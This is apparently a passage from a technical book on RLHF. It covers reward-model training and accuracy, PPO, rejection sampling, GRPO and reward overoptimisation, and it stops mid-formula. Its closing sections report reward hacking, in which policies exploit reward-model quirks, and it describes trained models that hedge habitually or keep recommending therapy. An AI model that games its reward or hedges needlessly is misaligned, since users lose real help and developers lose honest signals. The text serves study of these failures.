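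Each response in an InstructGPT ranking of nine appears in eight different pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same responses repeatedly and overfitted within a single pass. They instead treated all the pairs from one ranking as a single batch element. The model scored each of the nine responses once, and the researchers averaged the loss over all 36 pairs. This took far less computation than scoring every pair separately, and the averaging stopped a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. Even so, they trained for only one pass, because further passes quickly made the model worse on comparisons outside the training data.

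An alternative is to model the whole ranking. The RLHF Book explains that the developers of the open Starling models used the Plackett–Luce formula, which treats a ranking as choosing the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. With two responses, it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

### Practising on the internet's preferences

Anthropic added a stage called preference-model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and training on the raters' data. In this stage, the model learns from millions of ready-made pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. These pairs are often unlike conversations between a user and an assistant, but *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* reports that training on them first let a model learn more from a small set of comparisons.

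The researchers got the best results when they pretrained the model on "good" and "bad" labels instead of full rankings. If text A was better than text B, they made one pair in which A labelled "good" should outscore A labelled "bad", and another in which B labelled "bad" should outscore B labelled "good", rather than training the model to score A above B. After later training on 500 pairs, models pretrained this way were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than models pretrained on the original rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points. This is probably because a full ranking teaches the model a fixed order, which it must unlearn when the next dataset orders things differently. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to support this explanation.

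With 500 comparison pairs, preference-model pretraining helped models above roughly a billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. The gain for large models was lower at 5,000 pairs. Anthropic had well over 100,000 comparisons for its April 2022 assistant, so the pretraining may have helped less there than these tests suggest.

### One reward model or two

Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did "much worse than chance" on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. This makes sense because a refusal tends to lose a helpfulness comparison and win a harmlessness one. They still trained a single model on both kinds of data, and found that larger models handled the mixture better and depended less on its proportions.

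Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A single model would have to judge whether a prompt was an attack as well as which response was better, and the team thought separating the tasks would make both easier. The helpfulness model also trained on safety comparisons, and about a tenth of the safety model's training mixture was helpfulness data. That data particularly improved the safety model's choices between two safe responses.

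The safety model's loss had an extra term that trained it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. This raised overall accuracy only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that the model identified at a fixed threshold rose from 73% to 90%. Most of the improvement wasn't reflected in accuracy on pairs, because a model can rank two unsafe responses correctly and still give both a passing score, a serious fault when its purpose is to discourage such responses.

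### How accurate the scores are

Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the rater's preferred response higher. To test whether InstructGPT's reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained a model on comparisons from four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose comparisons were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the raters. But OpenAI hired all of them through the same screening, so the test does not measure how well the scores would predict the preferences of a wider public.

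These figures look low partly because raters often disagreed. By the earlier rough estimate, even a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater only about 84% of the time.

Meta found that its reward models' accuracy depended heavily on how strongly the annotator had preferred the chosen response. The company measured this on 1,000 comparisons held out from each weekly batch.

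| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model on safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety model on helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

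All of these are close to chance on near-ties. Meta argued that the clear pairs matter most for improving the assistant. This is reasonable, since confusing two equally good answers does little harm. The table also supports having a separate helpfulness model more strongly than a separate safety model. The safety model was 7 points worse than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness, while the helpfulness model was less than 2 points worse at judging safety.

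Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of pairs, so InstructGPT's 72.4% and Meta's 63.2% do not show that OpenAI had the better reward model. Meta's helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, almost 9 points more than on Meta's own. Near-ties also became more common in Meta's data as Llama 2-Chat improved, because annotators were more often choosing between two good responses.

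Bai and colleagues saw the same effect within one project. Their final preference model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base data, 70% from the rejection-sampling data and 67% from the online data, with each set coming from better assistants than the last. A team that retrains every week may therefore see its accuracy fall even as its reward model improves, unless it also keeps testing on an old set of comparisons.

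Anthropic also tested its preference model on comparisons written to assess helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model picked the better answer in 86% of cases, but it was very confident in a few of its mistakes, which is more worrying than misjudging a near-tie. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search, while the other gives a fluent explanation but puts the number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The model scored the fluent answer much higher. People had written both answers, and the model had trained only on text from AI models, which may explain why it did so badly. Even so, rewarding confident errors over admissions of ignorance is a poor way to train an assistant to be honest.

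### Calibration

A reward model can rank responses well and still be overconfident or underconfident. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often raters prefer the higher-scoring response, which should be 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2. Bai and colleagues tested this on held-out comparisons. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning raters preferred the higher-scoring response slightly more often than the scores implied.

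Calibration matters because the next stage uses the score itself as the reward. If an average gain of 1 means raters prefer the new policy 73% of the time, developers can use the scores to estimate how much better raters will find it. Bai and colleagues made this claim only for scores in the range they had tested. When they compared successive versions of their online policy, the preference model predicted much larger Elo gains than they measured from raters' choices. This was partly because the predictions used single replies to conversations that other models had begun, while raters held whole conversations with the models under test.

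The scores also become less reliable as responses get better. When Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell steadily as the threshold rose. They gave three reasons: differences between sophisticated answers are harder to judge, two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and the training data contain few excellent responses. More comparisons of mediocre responses would do little to fix that shortage. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards high scores, where the reward model has the least training data. This was Bai and colleagues' main reason for collecting fresh labels.

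### Reward models that write before they judge

Most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry models, according to the 2026 text of the RLHF Book. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, developers also train reward models on correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer, and a process reward model scores each step.

A generative reward model keeps the ordinary output layer and writes its judgement as text. The one in *EnGRICH* (2026) reads two responses, writes a short critique and then chooses A or B. In *UniCreative* (2026), which concerns creative writing, the reward model first writes criteria suited to the request. *UniCreative* argues that a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without something to compare it with, and that comparing responses side by side reduces the reward for length alone. Readers can inspect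 the written reasons, but a convincing critique may not be the real cause of the choice.

*EnGRICH* therefore tests the critiques as well as the choices. GPT-5.5 turns human annotators' written feedback on a HelpSteer3 pair into a checklist of three to seven points, and a matching procedure counts how many of them the model's critique recovers. The score is 2M / (a + h), where M is the amount of matching, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points on the checklist. A critique that makes six claims and fully matches three of four human points would score 6/10, or 0.6. Padding the critique with more claims would lower the score. The measure depends on how faithfully GPT-5.5 summarises the annotators' reasons.

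It is less clear whether a reward model chooses more accurately when it writes out a judgement first. The RLHF Book says that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on tests designed for reward models, but the research it cites on them dates from 2023 and 2024. In a test from that period, Meta simply asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs, compared with 63.2% for Meta's helpfulness model. But Meta's model had been trained on more than a million of Meta's comparisons and GPT-4 on none, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was. The result is therefore stronger evidence that training on the right comparisons helps than that a single score has a lasting advantage over a written judgement.

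## Updating the assistant with PPO and rejection sampling

Once developers have a reward model to score responses, they need an algorithm that uses its scores to update the policy. PPO and rejection sampling fine-tuning do this in quite different ways. Many developers have since moved to methods that drop one of PPO's models but keep most of its other parts.

### One iteration of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the algorithm in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It alternates between collecting a batch of new behaviour from the current policy and taking small gradient steps on that batch. For InstructGPT, one iteration went like this:

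1. The software draws 512 prompts at random from about 31,000 that customers had submitted. These prompts have no human labels.
2. The policy writes one response to each prompt.
3. The reward model scores each finished response.
4. The software subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.
5. A value model, which predicts how much reward is still to come, supplies an expected result for each token. The difference between the actual and expected results is the token's advantage.
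6. The software splits the batch into eight minibatches of 64 responses and takes one clipped gradient step on each. The value model also trains on the batch, so that its next predictions are closer.
7. The updated policy writes the responses for the next batch.

Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop for 256,000 responses, or 500 iterations and 4,000 gradient steps. Each prompt appeared about eight times on average.

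No person takes part in any of these steps. The policy generates new samples during the run, but all the human labels were collected before it began. New comparisons can affect the policy only after developers retrain the reward model and start PPO again. The same was true of the PPO runs at Anthropic and Meta.

### The reward and its penalty

For a prompt x and a response y, the reward that PPO tries to raise is

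R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives the response, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence.

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The software subtracts each token's share of the penalty at that token, but adds the reward model's score only at the last token.

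In an example with invented numbers, the policy answers the Moon-landing prompt with the plain story in 40 tokens, and the reward model scores it at 1.2. On average, each token is 28% more probable under the policy than under the reference model, which is a log ratio of 0.25 per token and 10 for the whole response. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the reward is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0.

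### Advantages

PPO compares the story's reward of 1.0 with the reward the policy usually gets on this prompt, as estimated by the value model. If the value model predicts 0.5 before the response begins, the story did 0.5 better than expected, and PPO should make its tokens more probable. If the value model predicts 1.5, the same story did worse than expected, and PPO should make its tokens less probable. Without subtracting the prediction, PPO would make good and mediocre responses alike more probable on an easy prompt where every response scores well.

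PPO implementations usually estimate the advantage for each token with a method called generalized advantage estimation. With no discount for later rewards, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic ran it, the formulas are

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward received at token t, V(s_t) is the value model's prediction just before that token, and V(s_{t+1}) is its prediction just after. A_t is the advantage, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the estimate relies on the value model. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, so the first token's advantage is everything that followed minus the opening prediction, or 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. At λ = 0 only the next prediction counts. If the value model's forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first token, the advantage is about 0.4.

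A low λ gives steadier estimates, because random variation in later tokens has less effect on the estimates for earlier ones. But it also lets the value model's errors directly affect the training signal.

### The clipped objective

PPO compares each token's probability under the policy in training with its probability when the batch was new:

ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t).

In this ratio, y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the part of the response before it, and π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. It is easy to confuse π_old with the reference model. The software replaces π_old at every iteration, while the reference model stays frozen for the whole run. The clipped objective is the average, over all tokens, of

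min(ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t).

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. If ε is 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose earlier steps on this batch have made the story's first token 1.4 times as probable as it was. Its advantage is 0.5, so the unclipped term is 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.70 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60. PPO uses the smaller term, 0.60. Making the token even more probable would not change this value, so the gradient from this token is zero. The table shows this case and three others, all with invented numbers.

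| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | PPO uses | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | No further push upwards |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Still pushes it up |
| −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.70 | Still pushes it down |
| −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | No further push downwards |

Clipping therefore stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once it has gone far enough in the right direction, but it never blocks the correction of a change in the wrong direction. The ratio can still pass the limits, because training on other tokens also shifts it. Clipping has no effect on the first minibatch of an iteration, when the policy has not yet changed and every ratio is 1.

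Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and clipping at 0.1 and 0.3 averaged 0.76 and 0.70. The best version that replaced the clip with a KL penalty between the old and new policies in each update averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the robot much worse than random. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used 0.2, although these results came from tiny networks controlling simulated bodies and are weak evidence about the best setting for a language model.

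### Three implementations

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant of April 2022 | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | SFT model trained with some pretraining text | Context-distilled model | Model from rejection sampling fine-tuning |
| Prompts | About 31,000, from customers | 137,000 from the comparison data and 369,000 written by a language model | From Meta's own dataset, with risky prompts tagged |
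| Reward | One reward model's score | One preference model's score | Safety or helpfulness score, rescaled |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models, 0.005 for 34B and 70B |
| Clip range (ε) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 1 to 4, with 4 for the online model | 1 |
| Scale | 500 iterations of 512 responses | Responses of up to 128 tokens | 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses |
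| Main addition | Pretraining text mixed into the updates (PPO-ptx) | Model-written prompts | Two reward models combined |

OpenAI's KL coefficient was 0.02, 20 times Anthropic's 0.001. Bai and colleagues found that the divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 points moves a predicted preference from 50% to about 52%. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". With OpenAI's coefficient, a divergence of 100 would have meant a penalty of 2 points, enough to cancel the reward advantage of a response with a predicted preference of 88%. Other factors, such as clipping, a low learning rate and the length of the run, must therefore have done more than the penalty to keep Anthropic's policy close to its starting point.

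Anthropic's other unusual choice was to train on prompts written by a model. The team showed a large language model about ten good human queries and had it write similar ones. The policy learned about as quickly from these as from the raters' prompts, so the researchers combined the two sets for variety. Nearly three-quarters of the combined prompts were model-written. This is an easy way to get more training prompts, but it adds no information about what people prefer, since the same preference model scores the responses.

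Bai and colleagues also saw "no good reason" to use the preference model's score directly as the reward, except that earlier work had done so. They suspected that a stronger penalty for bad responses might improve the assistant's worst behaviour.

Meta based the reward on either a safety score or a helpfulness score. It used the safety score if the prompt had been tagged during annotation as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety model scored the response below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. Suppose the Moon prompt is untagged and a response to it scores 0.9 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness. The reward starts from 0.7. If the safety score were 0.10, the reward would start from 0.10 regardless of the helpfulness score.

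Meta converted these scores, which lie between 0 and 1, back to an unbounded scale with the formula ln(p / (1 − p)), so that 0.7 becomes 0.85 and 0.1 becomes −2.20. It then rescaled them to a standard average and spread, which made training more stable and balanced the rewards against the KL penalty. Because of this rescaling, Meta's KL coefficients are not directly comparable with those for InstructGPT and Claude.

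The 0.15 threshold produced few false alarms. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Meta had to rely on the tags on risky prompts for many of the rest.

Each iteration on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations lasted roughly 18 to 37 hours. Meta had spread the model's weights over many machines, which suits gradient steps but slowed text generation about twentyfold. The engineers got around this by gathering the weights on each machine before generation. They decided when to stop a run by checking the policy on prompts outside the training set.

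### Repairing the benchmark losses

OpenAI's first PPO models followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to prefer unaligned models.

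Their remedy, PPO-ptx, mixes ordinary pretraining into reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

average of R(x, y) + γ × average of ln π(z),

where z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, π(z) is the probability that the policy gives it, and γ is a weight, set at 27.8. For every response the policy wrote, the software also trained it on eight pretraining passages, about two million in all. At each minibatch it computed the PPO gradient and the pretraining gradient in turn, then added them together.

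The mixture reduced the performance drops on every test, and the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raters liked its outputs about as much as those of plain PPO.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to a model that had not lost these skills. It sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. This is probably because the penalty acts only on responses to customers' prompts, while pretraining text covers many skills that those prompts never exercise.

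Anthropic did not mix in pretraining data, and its results were different. RLHF lowered its smaller models' scores on standard tests, but its 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on all of them except TriviaQA when given no worked examples. Model size alone cannot explain the difference, because OpenAI saw performance drop in a 175-billion-parameter model. The two companies also used mostly different tests and quite different training data, and neither ran an experiment that would separate these causes.

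### What the training achieved

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included carefully chosen examples to help it follow instructions. Raters preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

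These comparisons measure the effect of the whole pipeline, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written answers. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a fairer test of what the preference data and PPO added, and InstructGPT won about 73% of the time. The PPO-ptx run took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 4.9 for the SFT model.

OpenAI's own raters judged the outputs, but the result does not seem to depend on their tastes. A second group, who had labelled none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT also kept its advantage on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have favoured GPT-3.

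On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had made the model follow instructions more closely, which did not always make it safer. On tests of social bias it was no better than GPT-3.

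Some of InstructGPT's remaining faults probably came from the labels. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions to reward humility led raters to favour hedged answers, and that the reward model learned this preference. PPO would then have trained InstructGPT to hedge habitually. Further optimisation against a fixed reward model can worsen such faults until the score rises while real quality falls.

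### Rejection sampling fine-tuning

Meta's main method trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring of several responses to each prompt. This is much simpler than PPO because it needs no value model, advantages or clipping.

Rejection sampling works because the best of many attempts is usually better than a typical one. Suppose that 5% of the policy's responses to a prompt are excellent. Ten attempts then have a 40% chance of including an excellent response, and 100 attempts have a chance of over 99%. Training on the best responses makes excellent ones more common on the first attempt. Meta found that the gap between the best and median scores kept growing with the number of samples, up to 100.

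The sampled responses also need to vary, since 100 nearly identical responses are hardly better than one. A higher temperature makes them more varied but also more erratic. For a Llama 2-Chat model that had already been through RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. This optimum changed as training progressed, so the team had to keep adjusting the temperature.

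Meta compares rejection sampling with PPO in terms of breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it samples many responses to each prompt, but they all come from the policy as it stood at the start of the round. PPO samples only one response to each prompt in a batch, but it has more depth because the policy has already learned from every earlier batch. By building on those improvements, PPO may reach responses that the starting policy would almost never have written. Repeating rejection sampling narrows this difference, because each round starts from a better policy.

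Meta also saved work by sampling only from its 70-billion-parameter model and training the smaller ones to imitate the same winning responses. After RLHF-V4, Meta applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled again from the result.

Anthropic had used the same selection step without the training, showing raters the best of several responses. Bai and colleagues compared 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples per reply and found that raters liked the results better as the number rose. They judged their final PPO models to be, very roughly, at least as good as the best of 64 samples, although the two came from different stages of the project. Training the policy is therefore worthwhile in a product, because the trained policy writes one reply to each message instead of 64.

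Rejection sampling fine-tuning has a weakness: it discards the losing responses. The policy learns to write more like the winner but gets no information about how bad the others were. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a later mathematics model, reports some evidence that this matters. It tested a variant of rejection sampling that drew fresh samples from the current policy, treated all correct solutions alike and ignored the wrong ones. This variant did worse than a method that raised or lowered the probability of each solution according to its score. The second method also used a trained reward model, while the first checked answers by rule, so the weighting may not account for the whole difference.

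### Training without a value model

The winning method in that experiment was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and which has since displaced standard PPO in much published work. GRPO differs from PPO mainly by dropping the value model, for two reasons given in *DeepSeekMath*. A value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing. It is also hard to train well, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually gives a score only at the last one.

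GRPO gets its expected result from other responses to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of G responses, and the reward model scores them. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and every token in the response receives the same advantage. Suppose four responses to the Moon prompt score 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.72, so the advantages are roughly 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped objective as before. It moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss, which keeps the penalty from complicating the advantages.

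This arrangement suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because its scores are meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt. If the model scored all answers about the Moon 5 points too high, GRPO's advantages would not change. But if every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

A related method called RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the others in its group. For the response that scored 2.0, the others average 0.67, so its advantage is 1.33. *TRCA* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes both methods as simplifications of PPO that work for single responses but do little to identify which of an agent's many decisions led to success.

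GRPO saves memory but needs more samples. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses to each question, while InstructGPT's PPO drew one response per prompt in each batch. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing each response with the rest of its group.

DeepSeek soon used GRPO beyond mathematics, including on its general-purpose model V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that this brought the model closer to human preferences and raised its benchmark scores. For the reasoning model R1-Zero, the company also dropped the neural reward model and used rules to reward correct answers and proper formatting. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's researchers as explaining that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking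 in large-scale training. Such rules work only where software can check the answer, so they can't replace human preferences for most of what people ask an assistant.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely abandoned value models (also called critics) after R1, citing memory use, simplicity and unreliable predictions. GRPO was still in use in 2026, for example in *Marco DeepResearch*, where one AI judge graded a research agent's answers and a second rechecked the uncertain cases. Other developers instead adopted DPO, which needs neither a reward model nor fresh samples.

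PPO has not disappeared, however, and newer experiments suggest that the choice depends on how many samples a developer can afford. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They explain the results with an approximate formula for how closely an update points in the direction that would really raise the reward, where 1 is perfect:

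c / √(1 + ν / B).

B is the number of responses in the batch, ν measures the method's noise, and c is the accuracy it would reach with unlimited samples. A value model reduces noise but makes errors of its own that more samples cannot correct, so PPO tends to have a lower ν and a lower c. As an invented example, suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. With 64 responses per batch, PPO's accuracy is 0.50 and GRPO's is 0.23. With 4,096 responses, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.85.

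The experiments mostly followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its value model once batches reached 1,024 responses, but it only matched the versions that relied less on theirs. For agents carrying out long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO still led with batches of 512 responses and the two methods tied at 2,048, though the researchers trained each of these agents only once. Unlike InstructGPT's value model, the ones in these tests also had the help of information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem.

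Value models have returned most strongly in training for long tasks. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent trained with PPO. Its developers wanted to penalise a particular bad step, such as a faulty tool call, without marking down the whole session. They could also show the value model the final test results during training, which made its predictions more accurate. Their software often split one session into several pieces with different beginnings, so they had no natural group of responses to compare.

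The value model may also need fewer computing resources than its critics assumed. *SPPO* (2026) presents a version of PPO that works on whole responses instead of single tokens. It got its best average score by training a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model, while standard PPO struggled to improve on the starting model. OpenAI had paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter value model in 2022. But *SPPO*, like the mathematics and terminal experiments, used tasks with checkable answers, so none of these results settles which method works best when the reward comes from human comparisons.

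## How optimisation goes wrong against a fixed reward model

PPO and rejection sampling fine-tuning both raise the reward model's score, and at first people like the responses better too. With further training, the score often keeps rising while human preference stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation and usually describe it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

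*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, reports an early test of this problem with human judges. The researchers trained several policies against one reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and raters compared the policies' summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

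### Why the score stops tracking preference

The reward model is trained on comparisons of an earlier policy's responses, so it has to extrapolate as the policy's training makes other kinds of response more common. It will score some of these too low and others too high. Scores that are too high do more harm, because training makes the overrated responses more likely, while the damage from low scores is limited because the policy learns to avoid the underrated ones.

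In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water, and had a very small reward model pick the best of its answers. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. From 10 answers, the small model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the large model at 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a muddled description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the large model at −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole, which the large model scored highly. Because results on single questions are this erratic, the trend is clear only in averages over many prompts.

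This problem is different from noise. Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that a response scoring s above average is then better than average by an expected

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Higher-scoring responses are still better on average, so this kind of noise can't explain why quality falls. In the main experiments of "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", quality fell even though the labels had no random noise. The paper attributes the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may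 keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

More comparisons of the old policy's responses would average out raters' random mistakes, but they might not fix the mismatch. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that it can remain even with unlimited comparisons from the old policy. A reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, so training fits it best to the old policy's responses, and that fit is generally not the best one for the new policy's responses.

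### Anthropic's split-data test

Having raters judge the policy throughout a training run is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also looked for overoptimisation without new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained policies against one, the "train" model, and scored them with the other, the "test" model, which had no influence on the training. To make the scores comparable, they subtracted each model's average score on a held-out dataset.

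The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train preference model gave the higher average score, because the policy had learned to exploit features that this model rewarded and the other did not.

The experiment covered seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, all the policies trained against a 52-billion-parameter preference model, and in the other, each trained against one of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes then scored every policy. Policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model, and larger test models distinguished better between policies. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger preference models are more robust.

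As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the test can detect only errors that the two preference models do not share. Both halves contained judgements of the same earlier assistants, so both models might overrate the same unfamiliar response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add in *Helping or Herding?* that the models also shared their pretraining data, which may have hidden part of the problem. Overoptimisation could therefore have begun well before 150,000 samples. That number is also specific to this experiment, which limited responses to 32 tokens.

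Overoptimisation was more visible at an earlier stage of the same project, when some policies kept recommending therapy. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were well within the usual range. Bai and colleagues judged that these policies were overoptimised for harmlessness and probably underoptimised for helpfulness.

### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

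Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the preference model's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. A policy that had gained 1 point by a divergence of 4 would have gained about 2 points in total by a divergence of 16.

Their explanation concerns small changes to the policy. KL divergence is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference model, and near a minimum a smooth curve rises with the square of the distance. Nobody has yet optimised the starting policy for reward, so a small step in a good direction raises reward in proportion to the size of the step. Reward therefore grows with the square root of KL divergence.

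In the earlier toy case, for example, the plain story scores 2 and the physics lecture scores 0. Raising the story's share from 50% to 60% raises the average score by 0.2 points, at a divergence of about 0.020. Raising it to 70% instead doubles the gain to 0.4 but roughly quadruples the divergence to 0.082.

Bai and colleagues guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proved a bound of this shape for an idealised model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that model, a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K) in true reward. It may gain much less, because a policy can move away from its starting point without improving its responses.

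### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's scaling laws

Measuring how true quality changes during optimisation would require a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues simulated them. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

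They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which is rejection sampling from n responses without the fine-tuning. For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence as

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these formulas to the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

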